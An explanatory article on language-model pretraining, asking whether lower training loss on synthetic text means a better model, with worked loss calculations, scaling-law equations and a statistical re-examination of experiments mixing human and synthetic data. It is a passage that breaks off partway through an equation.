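# Does a lower training loss on synthetic data mean a better language model?

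## What pretraining loss measures and what synthetic text is

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers track its progress with the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text it is learning from. A lower loss used to usually mean a better model. But much of the training text now comes from other language models, and when two models train on different text, the one with the lower training loss can still be worse at predicting what people write, at answering questions, or at both.

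### From probabilities to loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

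The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base-2 logarithms the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

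Suppose "The cat sat down" is four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The penalties are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, for a total of 8 bits, or an average of 2 bits (1.39 nats) per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss in nats, here e^1.39 ≈ 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. The text is 16 bytes long, so the loss is 8/16 = 0.5 bits per byte.

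Bits per byte allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. Suppose a second model's tokenizer cuts the same text into eight pieces, and the model's penalties also add up to 8 bits. Its loss is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2, half the first model's, although the two predicted the text equally well. Both models score 0.5 bits per byte. Kaplan and colleagues likewise noted that some constants in their equations depend on the vocabulary and so have no fundamental meaning.

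Measuring loss in bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the loss still depends on the text. Each body of text has its own entropy, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach on it. Boilerplate has lower entropy than poetry, so a page of it takes fewer bits to encode under any tokenizer.

### Five measurements that go by similar names

Researchers often write "loss" or "performance" without saying which text they scored. When a model is trained on a mixture of human and synthetic text, these words could mean at least five things.

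| Measurement | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Training loss | Prediction of the mixture the model is learning from |
| Held-out loss on the same mixture | Prediction of other documents from that mixture, synthetic ones included |
| Human-text loss | Prediction of text by people that developers kept out of training |
| Gold-answer loss | Prediction of the correct answer to a benchmark question, given the question |
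| Task accuracy | The share of benchmark questions the model gets right |

The top two rows usually agree. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used the smoothed training loss in place of a test loss when they fitted the equations in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, because their models saw fewer tokens than the corpus contained and nearly every batch was new to the model when it was scored. The rows stop agreeing when the training data is repeated. In *It's All Training* (2026), the French company Pleias and its academic partners trained a comparison model about 17 times over on roughly 9 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and they attribute its low loss to the repeats.

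Held-out documents guard against that sort of memorization, but they don't help with the puzzle about synthetic text, because a test set drawn from a mixture that is 40% synthetic is itself 40% synthetic. That puzzle requires a test set of human writing. A common choice is Paloma, a benchmark that samples Wikipedia, web crawls, social media, code and other sources. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) score their models on Paloma in bits per byte, weighting the sources equally. Human text for training must now be chosen carefully too. For their "natural" corpus, they kept only web documents from archive files dated before 2023, to reduce the amount of model-written text.

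Human-text loss weights every token equally, so a comma counts as much as a date needed to answer a question. Gold-answer loss counts only the tokens of the correct answer, but it can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.20 and a wrong option 0.35, and further training raises the correct option to 0.30 while the wrong one stays at 0.35. The gold-answer loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20 nats, but the model still gets the question wrong.

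The choice of loss measurement can change which training mixture looks best, so a developer who reports only "loss" could justify different mixtures. Roberts and colleagues varied the fraction of training text that another model had rewritten and estimated the best fraction for each measurement. The estimate levelled off at 32% for human-text loss on Paloma, while it rose to 100% for gold-answer loss on mathematics and on code.

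### Why a lower loss came to stand for a better model

The habit of treating a single loss figure as a measure of general ability has good empirical support. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the loss fell along smooth power laws as they increased the model's size, the amount of data or the computation. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. The loss was higher there than on WebText2, but by a roughly constant amount, so a model that improved on one collection improved on the others. That finding did a lot to encourage the habit. All of those collections date from before model-written text was common.

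Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted the final losses with an equation that is still the standard starting point:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" models the loss as E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect model of the data would still incur, which the paper identifies with the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, because even an ideally trained network with N parameters falls short of a perfect predictor. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

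They tested the equation on a pair of models with the same computing budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens; Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (with rounding)

so the smaller model should win, narrowly. It did, and on tasks the margin was not narrow. Chinchilla had fewer bits per byte on every part of the Pile, a large collection of mostly human text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and on the BIG-bench tasks 65.1% against 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves put more weight on the tasks, because a model that has seen four times as much text is likelier to have seen some of the test passages. Still, a difference of about 0.06 nats in predicted loss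 had gone together with a clear difference in ability, and developers drew the obvious lesson.

The kind of data hardly changed between these models, which the lesson left out. All of the main scaling runs used one mixture of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia, and Gopher's training data came from the same sources in slightly different proportions. E was therefore the same for every model in the comparison, and a lower loss could only come from the other two terms. E makes up 1.69 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats. If a change of training text lowered E by 0.1 nats, the training loss would fall by more than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, with no improvement in the model.

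Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on two other datasets, a web crawl and a collection of GitHub code, and again found that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. This is evidence that the trade-off between size and data carries over from one dataset to another, but it doesn't show that a loss of 2.0 means the same thing on web pages as on code. The scaling law's constants are also unsettled. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructs the original data to re-examine them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, presents scaling laws as local empirical models rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

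Newer work lets the floor vary with the training text. Roberts and colleagues keep the two terms for size and data but replace the constant E with a function of the fraction of rewritten text. They measure loss on a fixed test set, so the floor in their equation depends on how much the training text differs from the test text. The Pleias team fitted curves to the training loss instead, and got a lower floor on their synthetic corpus than on Wikipedia or on filtered PDF documents. They did not conclude that the synthetic corpus was better, because loss "is not directly comparable across corpora", and they also compared the same models on tasks.

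### Generated textbooks and rephrased text

Synthetic text here means text that one language model writes and another trains on. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare different kinds of data. Their paper, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, divides synthetic text into generated textbooks and rephrased text. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, makes nearly the same distinction between a "generator-driven" approach and "source rephrasing".

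To generate a textbook, a language model starts from a topic. One prompt template, printed in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024), is for a detailed course unit on a given topic and subtopic. The unit should be written for a reader who already knows the basics, in a narrative style like that of the journalist Michael Lewis, and end with a multiple-choice question. If the topic is "weather" and the subtopic is "how hail forms", the model produces several passages on hail. The facts, the wording and any mistakes come from what the model learned in its own training.

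The best-known open collection of this kind is Cosmopedia. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, created it following the example of Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained heavily on synthetic textbooks and did well for their size. *More Data or Better Data?* (2025) reports that Hugging Face gathered topics from sources such as Stanford courses, Khan Academy, OpenStax and WikiHow, then prompted the model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to write about each for different audiences and in different styles. This produced more than 30 million files and 25 billion tokens. Much of the work went into avoiding repetition, and Hugging Face listed curating prompts to cover many topics with few duplicates among the main lessons. The prompts drew on web material, and *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes the collection as textbooks and blog posts generated from "curated web seeds". But a seed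 only sets the subject, and the generated text need not keep what the seed page said.

Cosmopedia has since become a standard dataset for testing whether synthetic text harms models. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, trained small models from scratch on mixtures of Cosmopedia and human text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 24.31 with human text alone to 46.12 with Cosmopedia alone. The researchers regard this increase as a form of model collapse, the decline of models trained on model-written text.

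To produce rephrased text, a model receives a whole document written by a person and an instruction to put it into another form. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tried a dozen such instructions, including "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial" and requests for a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a mathematical word problem. Given a rambling forum post about descaling a kettle, the tutorial prompt should yield numbered steps with the same vinegar and the same waiting time. The model mostly rewords content already in the source, which may be why a small model is enough. In their experiments, generators with more than about a billion parameters brought little or no further benefit with most prompts. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens,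 and judged the results by task accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

Some collections fall between the two kinds. Pleias's SYNTH corpus consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers that models generated from passages in 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Each item is based on a particular human text but is not a rewrite of it.

Niklaus and colleagues call synthetic data "a standard component" of training. For example, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the developer Arcee, and about 6.5 trillion of those were rephrased web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all of the synthetic text went into that mixture, it made up roughly two fifths of the total.

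Nvidia sorts the web pages for its *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) into five groups by quality, two of them synthetic, and adds synthetic data written as instructions and answers. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it also generated questions and answers from only the training portions of many public datasets. In a trial on 100 billion tokens, adding this material raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while its mathematics average stayed about the same. Practice with the question format may account for part of the gain.

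## The view that a lower training loss can mark a worse model

The clearest case for distrusting training loss is an experiment in which ranking otherwise identical models by training loss gave the reverse of their ranking by loss on human text. Zhu and colleagues ran it for the paper in which they tested Cosmopedia, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They warn that the more synthetic text a developer adds to the training mixture, the lower the training loss and the worse the finished model. There is strong evidence that such a model predicts human writing less well, but only thin evidence that it does worse on tasks.

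### Five mixtures of human and synthetic text

The human text came from Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI assembled from web pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, old books and Wikipedia. The synthetic text was Cosmopedia. Zhu and colleagues mixed the two so that 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the text was synthetic, and trained a new model on each mixture. They did this with both OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design, at 124 million parameters, and the Allen Institute's OLMo design, at 237 million.

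The researchers held the total amount of text fixed, so every synthetic token replaced a human one. The experiment therefore measures whether a Cosmopedia token is as useful as a Dolma token. It doesn't test the more common situation, in which a developer runs short of human text and adds synthetic text to it. Training from scratch also matters, because a model already trained on a lot of human text could still use what it had learned from that text.

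For GPT-2, the training loss falls as the synthetic share rises. Zhu and colleagues show this only as curves, without final values, so the direction is clear but the size of the fall is uncertain. Their histograms of document perplexity suggest that the loss falls because Cosmopedia, the synthetic dataset, is easier to predict.

### Perplexity on human text

Zhu and colleagues then measured each GPT-2 model's perplexity on 22 domains of the Pile, the collection on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. The averages below are calculated directly from the 22 domain figures. The "extra loss" column converts each domain's change in perplexity back into loss and averages the results, so that domains with high perplexity don't dominate the average.

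| Synthetic share | Average perplexity, 22 domains | Extra loss (nats per token) | Wikipedia | ArXiv | GitHub | EuroParl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.37 | – | 24.31 | 22.26 | 4.15 | 30.73 |
| 25% | 22.31 | 0.04 | 25.88 | 21.86 | 4.35 | 35.02 |
| 50% | 23.90 | 0.10 | 27.57 | 22.50 | 4.67 | 41.99 |
| 75% | 27.03 | 0.22 | 30.68 | 24.35 | 5.30 | 56.32 |
| 100% | 49.30 | 0.79 | 46.12 | 35.60 | 12.00 | 129.75 |

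Perplexity slightly more than doubles from the first row to the last, and it gets worse in all 22 domains. Loss rises by 0.79 nats, about thirteen times the gap that the scaling law predicted between Gopher and Chinchilla, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the two comparisons use different test text. A developer who chose among these five models by training loss would pick the one that predicts human writing worst.

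The damage varies widely by domain. The figure for EuroParl, which holds the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages, more than quadruples, from 30.73 to 129.75. It nearly triples for GitHub code and roughly triples for Project Gutenberg's old books, the Enron company's emails and YouTube subtitles, but rises by only 60% for ArXiv papers and 54% for the medical papers of PubMed Central. The overall result does not depend on EuroParl, since the average over the other 21 domains still rises from 20.93 to 45.47.

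Cosmopedia consists of explanatory English prose, and the model trained on it does best on other explanatory English prose. It does worst on foreign languages, code, emails and nineteenth-century novels, of which Dolma has at least some and Cosmopedia has almost none. So part of the rise in perplexity must come from Cosmopedia's subject matter and style, regardless of who or what wrote it. A model trained only on human-written school textbooks would presumably also do badly on EuroParl. Zhu and colleagues did not train such a model, so their mixtures can't separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of a narrow collection. They did look for causes in Cosmopedia's overused word sequences, and tried document selection and token editing as remedies.

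The missing control hardly matters to the narrower question of whether training loss is a safe guide, because training loss fell while loss on human text rose, whatever the cause.

Most of the rise also comes from removing the last quarter of the human text. Average loss rises by 0.22 nats as the synthetic share goes from zero to 75%, and by another 0.57 nats, more than 70% of the total, when the share reaches 100%. At 25%, it rises by only 0.04 nats, and perplexity improves in two domains, from 22.26 to 21.86 on ArXiv and from 15.49 to 15.38 on PubMed Central. A modest amount of varied human text seems to protect the model from most of the harm. Perplexity doubles only for the model trained on no human text, which few developers would build on purpose. The synthetic text for Trinity Large was also mostly rephrased web text, which Zhu and colleagues did not include in these mixtures.

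### The same test with OLMo

Zhu and colleagues tested the OLMo models on seven other collections, most of them web crawls. With Cosmopedia alone, perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 187.36 to 1,605.73, and the average over the seven rose from 147.87 to 663.06.

At a 25% share, average perplexity rises by well under 1%, from 147.87 to 148.80. It falls slightly on WikiText-103, to 185.50, and also falls on both parts of M2D2, which draws on Wikipedia and scientific papers (from 88.24 to 87.34 and from 86.15 to 81.53). It barely changes on mC4, a large web crawl (from 208.91 to 208.94). It rises on the other three collections, most of all on RedPajama, another open training corpus, from 175.38 to 183.93. At a 50% share, the average reaches 187.52 and perplexity is higher on every collection.

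With OLMo, a quarter of the training mixture could be synthetic with almost no increase in loss on human text. The claim that more synthetic text always means a worse model is therefore wrong for small shares, and can only hold for large ones.

The OLMo perplexities are also suspiciously high. The model trained on human text alone had a perplexity of 187 on WikiText-103, while the smaller GPT-2 model had 24.31 on the Pile's Wikipedia text. Different tokenizers and test passages could account for some of that gap, but the OLMo models also do worse on tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense with two options per question, OLMo trained on human text scored 56.69% and GPT-2 scored 64.42%. On ARC-Easy, which has grade-school science questions with mostly four options, they scored 31.73% and 44.40%. OLMo looks like a model that had barely begun to learn, so its perplexities are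 some evidence of the direction of the effect but little evidence of its size.

### Scores on tasks

Most developers treat predicting human text as a means to an end, so the stronger form of the warning is that a model with a lower training loss can be less capable. Zhu and colleagues tested the GPT-2 models on seven sets of questions and scored them by the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 0% synthetic | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
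|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 32.68 | 27.91 | 30.84 | 29.50 | 28.89 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 23.03 | 21.37 | 22.58 | 22.65 | 22.58 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 51.30 | 50.12 | 52.41 | 49.80 | 49.72 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 64.42 | 63.93 | 63.33 | 63.44 | 63.00 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 44.40 | 43.94 | 44.02 | 44.53 | 46.30 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 60.98 | 62.29 | 62.14 | 61.56 | 54.53 |
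| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 15.00 | 15.40 | 16.00 | 17.20 | 16.80 |
| Average | 41.69 | 40.71 | 41.62 | 41.24 | 40.26 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the relation between synthetic share and performance as a negative correlation, which is right for perplexity but overstates the pattern in these averages. The average score drops by a point at 25%, recovers nearly all of it at 50%, and then slips again. Nobody has proposed a reason why training data that is 25% Cosmopedia should hurt GPT-2 more than data that is 50% Cosmopedia, and the simplest reading is that swings of about a point happen by chance with models and tests of this size. On TruthfulQA alone, the score falls by nearly five points at 25% and regains three at 50%.

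The all-synthetic model has the lowest average, which seems to fit the warning, but BoolQ accounts for the final drop. From 75% to 100% synthetic data, the average falls by 0.98 points. BoolQ falls by seven points, which alone lowers the seven-task average by 1.00. Without BoolQ the averages are 38.47, 37.11, 38.20, 37.85 and 37.88, so the last step, which caused most of the rise in human-text loss, barely changes the average of the other six tasks.

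The seven-point drop on BoolQ is nearly six standard errors for a test of about 3,200 questions, too big to be an accident of which questions were included. It still may not be a loss of reading ability. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs yes/no questions that people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages containing the answers. "Yes" is correct for about 62% of the questions, so a program that always prints "yes" would get that score. People scored 90%, and the best system in the paper reached 80.4% after extra training on related material.

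The first four GPT-2 models scored between 60.98% and 62.29% on BoolQ, about what a model would score by nearly always answering "yes", regardless of the passage. The all-synthetic model scored 54.53%. A model that answered "yes" at random to a little over two thirds of the questions would get the same score. The most likely explanation is that none of the five models could do the task, and that training on Cosmopedia made the last one less prone to answer "yes". The BoolQ scores can't show whether the training also changed any of the model's abilities.

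Several of the other tasks are no better as tests of small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies each of five models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the same human text. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. All five sizes performed at chance on LogiQA and WinoGrande, and clearly above it on ARC-Easy and PIQA. The GPT-2 scores in the table fit that finding. Guessing gets 25% on LogiQA, which has four options per question, and 50% on WinoGrande, which has two. On OpenBookQA, which also has four options, every model in the table scores below guessing. That can happen because a model picks the answer with the most probable wording, and a wrong answer in common words can beat a right one in unusual words.

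That leaves ARC-Easy and PIQA as the tasks on which a model of this size has shown real knowledge. When the training data goes from 0% to 100% synthetic, PIQA falls by 1.4 points and ARC-Easy rises by 1.9. OpenBookQA, which is weaker evidence, rises by 1.8. One would hope for a gain on school science from training on textbooks.

### Is OLMo's one-point drop more than noise?

At first sight, the OLMo results support the warning better. The averages on six tasks, the same set without BoolQ, fall at every step, from 33.68 to 33.59, 33.25, 32.83 and 32.68. If the mixture made no difference, five averages would come out in this order once in 120 times.

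The fall is one point in all, and Zhu and colleagues give a standard error for each score, so it is possible to check how much one point means. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the test had used other questions of the same kind. For a model that gets a fraction p of n questions right it is √(p(1 − p)/n). WinoGrande has 1,267 questions, so a model that gets 52% of them right has a standard error of 1.4 points. Over the six tasks the errors run from about 1 to 1.5 points. Treating the tasks as independent, the error on the average for the human-text model is

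√(1.55² + 1.03² + 1.40² + 1.16² + 0.96² + 1.54²) / 6 ≈ 0.53 points

The all-synthetic model's average has almost the same standard error, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.53² + 0.52²) ≈ 0.74 points. A drop of 1.00 is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally able models would show a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. By the usual convention, the gap would have to be about 1.5 points to count as more than chance.

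This calculation is too strict in one respect. Both models answered the same questions, and if they tend to get the same ones right, some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question and publishing the paired errors and the correlation between scores. For controlled experiments, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports detecting differences several times smaller this way. OLMo's one-point drop would pass the conventional threshold if the two models' right and wrong answers had a correlation of about 0.53 or more, which is plausible. But Zhu and colleagues give only the separate errors, so the correlation is unknown.

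In another respect the calculation is too lenient, because it leaves out random variation between training runs. The same model trained on the same mixture with a different random seed will give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two copies of a model with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions by the end of training, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two of the fifty runs, both of which had sudden spikes in their loss. According to *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), a researcher should look for a difference larger than the one a change of seed produces before concluding that one training set is better than another. Zhu and colleagues report only one set of scores per mixture, so nobody can apply that standard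 directly to their models.

Other studies' estimates of the variation between training runs differ widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, the variation between runs with different seeds was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. If that held for OLMo, the error on the difference would grow from 0.74 to about 1.7 points, and the drop would be indistinguishable from noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times on different data, and the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Scores on single tasks varied more, with ARC-Easy ranging from 73.8% to 75.1%. Noise as small as that in the average would hardly change the calculation for OLMo. But the three runs shared their first 90%, including the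 starting values, so they understate how much complete reruns would differ.

With either estimate, the published errors are too large to establish a one-point drop. The five averages do fall in a steady order, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the results on separate tasks weaken it. Between the first mixture and the last, TruthfulQA falls by 3.8 points and WinoGrande by 2.7, which together account for more than the whole decline in the average. WinoGrande is also one of the tasks on which models of this size only guess. ARC-Easy rises at every step, from 31.73% to 33.33%, so steady order is as much evidence of an improvement in school science as of a general decline.

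### Small models and an uncertain token count

Even a clean result on these models might not hold for a commercial one. Chinchilla has more than 500 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model. It is also unclear how long Zhu and colleagues trained, because they give 50 billion tokens in the main text but list 8.4 billion unique tokens in an appendix.

The amount of repetition in training affects how much of the fall in training loss can be attributed to the synthetic text itself. Cosmopedia contains about 25 billion tokens, so a model that trained on 50 billion tokens of Cosmopedia alone must have read it about twice, while Dolma is large enough to need no repetition. Some of the low training loss at 100% synthetic text could then come from rereading, as it did for the Wikipedia model that Pleias trained. If instead each model made six passes over 8.4 billion tokens, every mixture was repeated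 equally and the comparison is fairer. If the entire training run was 8.4 billion tokens, there was no repetition, but the run was about 2,000 times shorter than Trinity Large's. None of these possibilities casts doubt on the rise in human-text loss, which Zhu and colleagues measured on separate text.

In a larger experiment, Kang and colleagues generated textbooks with a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, using keywords from web pages as seeds, and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They tested the models on WikiText-103 and on 14 English domains of the Pile, leaving out code and mathematics. The models trained only on textbooks again predicted human text notably worse than the models trained only on web pages. A lack of code or foreign languages in the textbooks can't explain this, since the tests included neither.

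The results for mixtures were more encouraging than those of Zhu and colleagues. A model with 1 billion parameters did worse with 67% textbooks than with web text alone, but better with 33% once training passed about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share for small models on small training budgets was often under 5%, and it grew with scale. The slight harm to GPT-2 at 25% may therefore be specific to small models and short runs. However, the advantage of the 33% mixture seemed to shrink as the models got larger, and the human text it was compared with was an unfiltered web crawl, which is easier to beat than Dolma.

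Kang and colleagues judged their mixtures by loss, and they name the lack of benchmark tests as a limitation of their study. Their experiment therefore supports only the part of the claim that already had good evidence, that a model trained wholly or mostly on generated textbooks predicts human text worse. For GPT-2, those predictions got worse while the training loss improved. The only evidence that such a model is also worse at tasks is still a BoolQ score lower than always answering "yes" would earn, and a one-point drop in models whose answers were mostly guesses.

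## The view that loss on held-out human text remains a good guide

In Zhu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, training loss favored the wrong model, but the Pile results revealed the error. Many researchers think this settles the puzzle. They hold that training loss is simply the wrong loss to use, and that loss on a fixed set of human text still ranks models by ability, whatever they trained on. Three studies from 2026 rely on this view and also give some evidence for it. There was a practical reason to adopt it in these studies, since task scores are noisy in small models and human-text loss changes smoothly enough to fit equations to.

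### Repeated and paraphrased text on one curve

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) provide the most direct support in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They asked how much a developer with limited text can gain by training on it repeatedly or by paraphrasing it. Their models had 14 million to 600 million parameters, and the training samples were 30 million to 30 billion tokens from Dolma 3, a successor to the Dolma collection. They trained some models on the same sample more than once, and others on a single copy mixed with up to 16 paraphrases of each document by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They then scored every model on Dolma 3 documents held out of training.

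The researchers then plotted task results against that loss. They scored five of the easier tasks by accuracy, including LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a scene) and OpenBookQA. Models this small get almost nothing right on school mathematics, trivia and programming, so for those the researchers measured loss on the correct answers instead. In every plot, the repeated and paraphrased runs, at all sizes, fell on a single curve. Two models with the same loss on human text did about equally well on tasks, even if one had trained on repeated real documents and the other on a lot of text generated by SmolLM2.

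Qin and colleagues conclude that this loss is a "sufficient statistic" for ability, meaning that the training recipe adds no information once the loss is known. The plots can't establish this. The largest model has more than 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the points cover a wide range of losses. Over such a range, they can appear to fall on a single curve even if paraphrased text shifts scores by a point or so at any given loss. The researchers publish no measure of the scatter around the curve. The plots do make a large gap between the two kinds of training unlikely.

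To describe how much the extra text is worth, they extend Hoffmann and colleagues' equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + η × D′)^b

D is the number of fresh human tokens, and D′ is the number of extra tokens from repetition or paraphrasing. The new quantity η is the token effectiveness, the value of one extra token as a fraction of a fresh one. It runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as new) and shrinks as the extra text piles up:

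η = (c/r) × (1 − e^(−r/c)), where r = D′/D

When r is small, η is close to 1. As r grows, the total η × r approaches the ceiling c, so a corpus can never be worth more than 1 + c times its own size. The ceiling depends on the size of the model and on how much fresh text it has:

c = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, both exponents came out at about −0.4. For paraphrasing they were much steeper, with ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30.

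For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens (20 per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla), the fitted constants imply that repeated text can add at most about 4.0 times the value of the fresh data, and paraphrased text at most about 0.72 times. Adding 48 billion tokens of repeated text is equivalent to adding roughly 30 billion fresh tokens, while the same amount of paraphrased text is equivalent to fewer than 9 billion. At 30 million parameters and the same ratio, paraphrasing has the higher ceiling, at about 35 times the fresh data compared with about 14 for repetition.

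### Thirty-two rephrasings of every document

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, worked with much less text. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens from DCLM, an open collection of filtered web pages, but set no limit on computation, and trained a model with 300 million parameters. When they used the human text alone and tuned the number of passes over it, their best loss on held-out DCLM pages was 3.55.

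They then had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much stronger model from Meta, rewrite each document as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times, and mixed the rewrites into the training data. The loss fell with every increase in the number of rewrites and was levelling off at 3.41 by 32. Training on the Wikipedia-style rewrites made the model better at predicting ordinary web pages. The improvement can't come from the test becoming easier, because the test pages included no synthetic text.

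A drop of 0.14 in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers converted it into an amount of data. Their earlier experiments had shown that the part of the loss above 1.89 is inversely proportional to D^0.23, where D is the amount of data. The baseline's loss is 1.66 above that level and the rephrased model's is 1.52, so a developer without rephrasings would need about (1.66/1.52)^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47 times as much human text to do as well. The researchers report 1.48, presumably from unrounded losses.

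The order of the documents also mattered. Ordinary training scatters the 32 rephrasings of a page among thousands of unrelated documents. Kim and colleagues instead joined all the versions of a page into one long document, a "megadoc", with the original at the end. This raised the gain in data efficiency from 1.48 to 1.64 times. Another kind of megadoc, in which Llama inserted explanations between successive parts of the original page, raised it to 1.80 times.

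Average accuracy on PIQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and ARC-Easy rose by 5% with simple rephrasing, 6% with joined rephrasings and 9% with inserted explanations. The three methods ranked in the same order on loss. The researchers had chosen all training settings by human-text loss alone, so the benchmarks were a fair check on that choice. But there were only three benchmarks, all easy, and accuracy improved less regularly than loss as the number of rephrasings grew.

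A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained more than the small model from the same synthetic text, by at least 0.06. This suggests that the small model wasn't just absorbing what Llama knew, because a stronger model should then have had less to gain. The human text also helped. With two rephrasings per document joined together, the loss was 3.456 with the real pages mixed in and 3.521 without them. Kang and colleagues likewise found that mixtures had a lower loss than synthetic text alone.

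In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) ran a similar experiment but measured accuracy. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that Hoffmann and colleagues' results would recommend. They trained the rewriter to stay faithful to its source and to favor material that the model had not yet learned. Measured by average accuracy on nine tasks, the rewritten text was equivalent to 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as plain repetition was. At the two larger model sizes, it gave higher accuracy than the same amount of fresh text. So when human text is scarce, rewriting it improves accuracy as well as loss.

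### A floor that depends on the synthetic share

In the scaling law that Roberts and colleagues fitted, the floor varies with the synthetic share. The full equation for the loss on a fixed test set has four terms:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The terms in N and D are the familiar costs of a limited model and limited training. D now counts all training tokens, and R is the share of them that a model has rewritten. T is the amount of natural text available, and F is a penalty for overusing it:

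F = P × (1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

The expression (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the natural text, so F is zero until the first pass is complete. F then grows with each pass, though rewrites in the mixture dilute it.

E(R) is the floor, the loss that an unlimited model would reach after unlimited training on the mixture. Such a model would learn the mixture's probabilities exactly. Its loss on the test set would be the entropy of the test text plus a penalty for any mismatch between the mixture and that text. Statisticians call the penalty the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Roberts and colleagues approximate it by dividing the test text into a part that natural documents cover better and a part that rewrites cover better:

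E(R) = E₀ − u × ln(1 − (1 − p)R) − v × ln(q + (1 − q)R)

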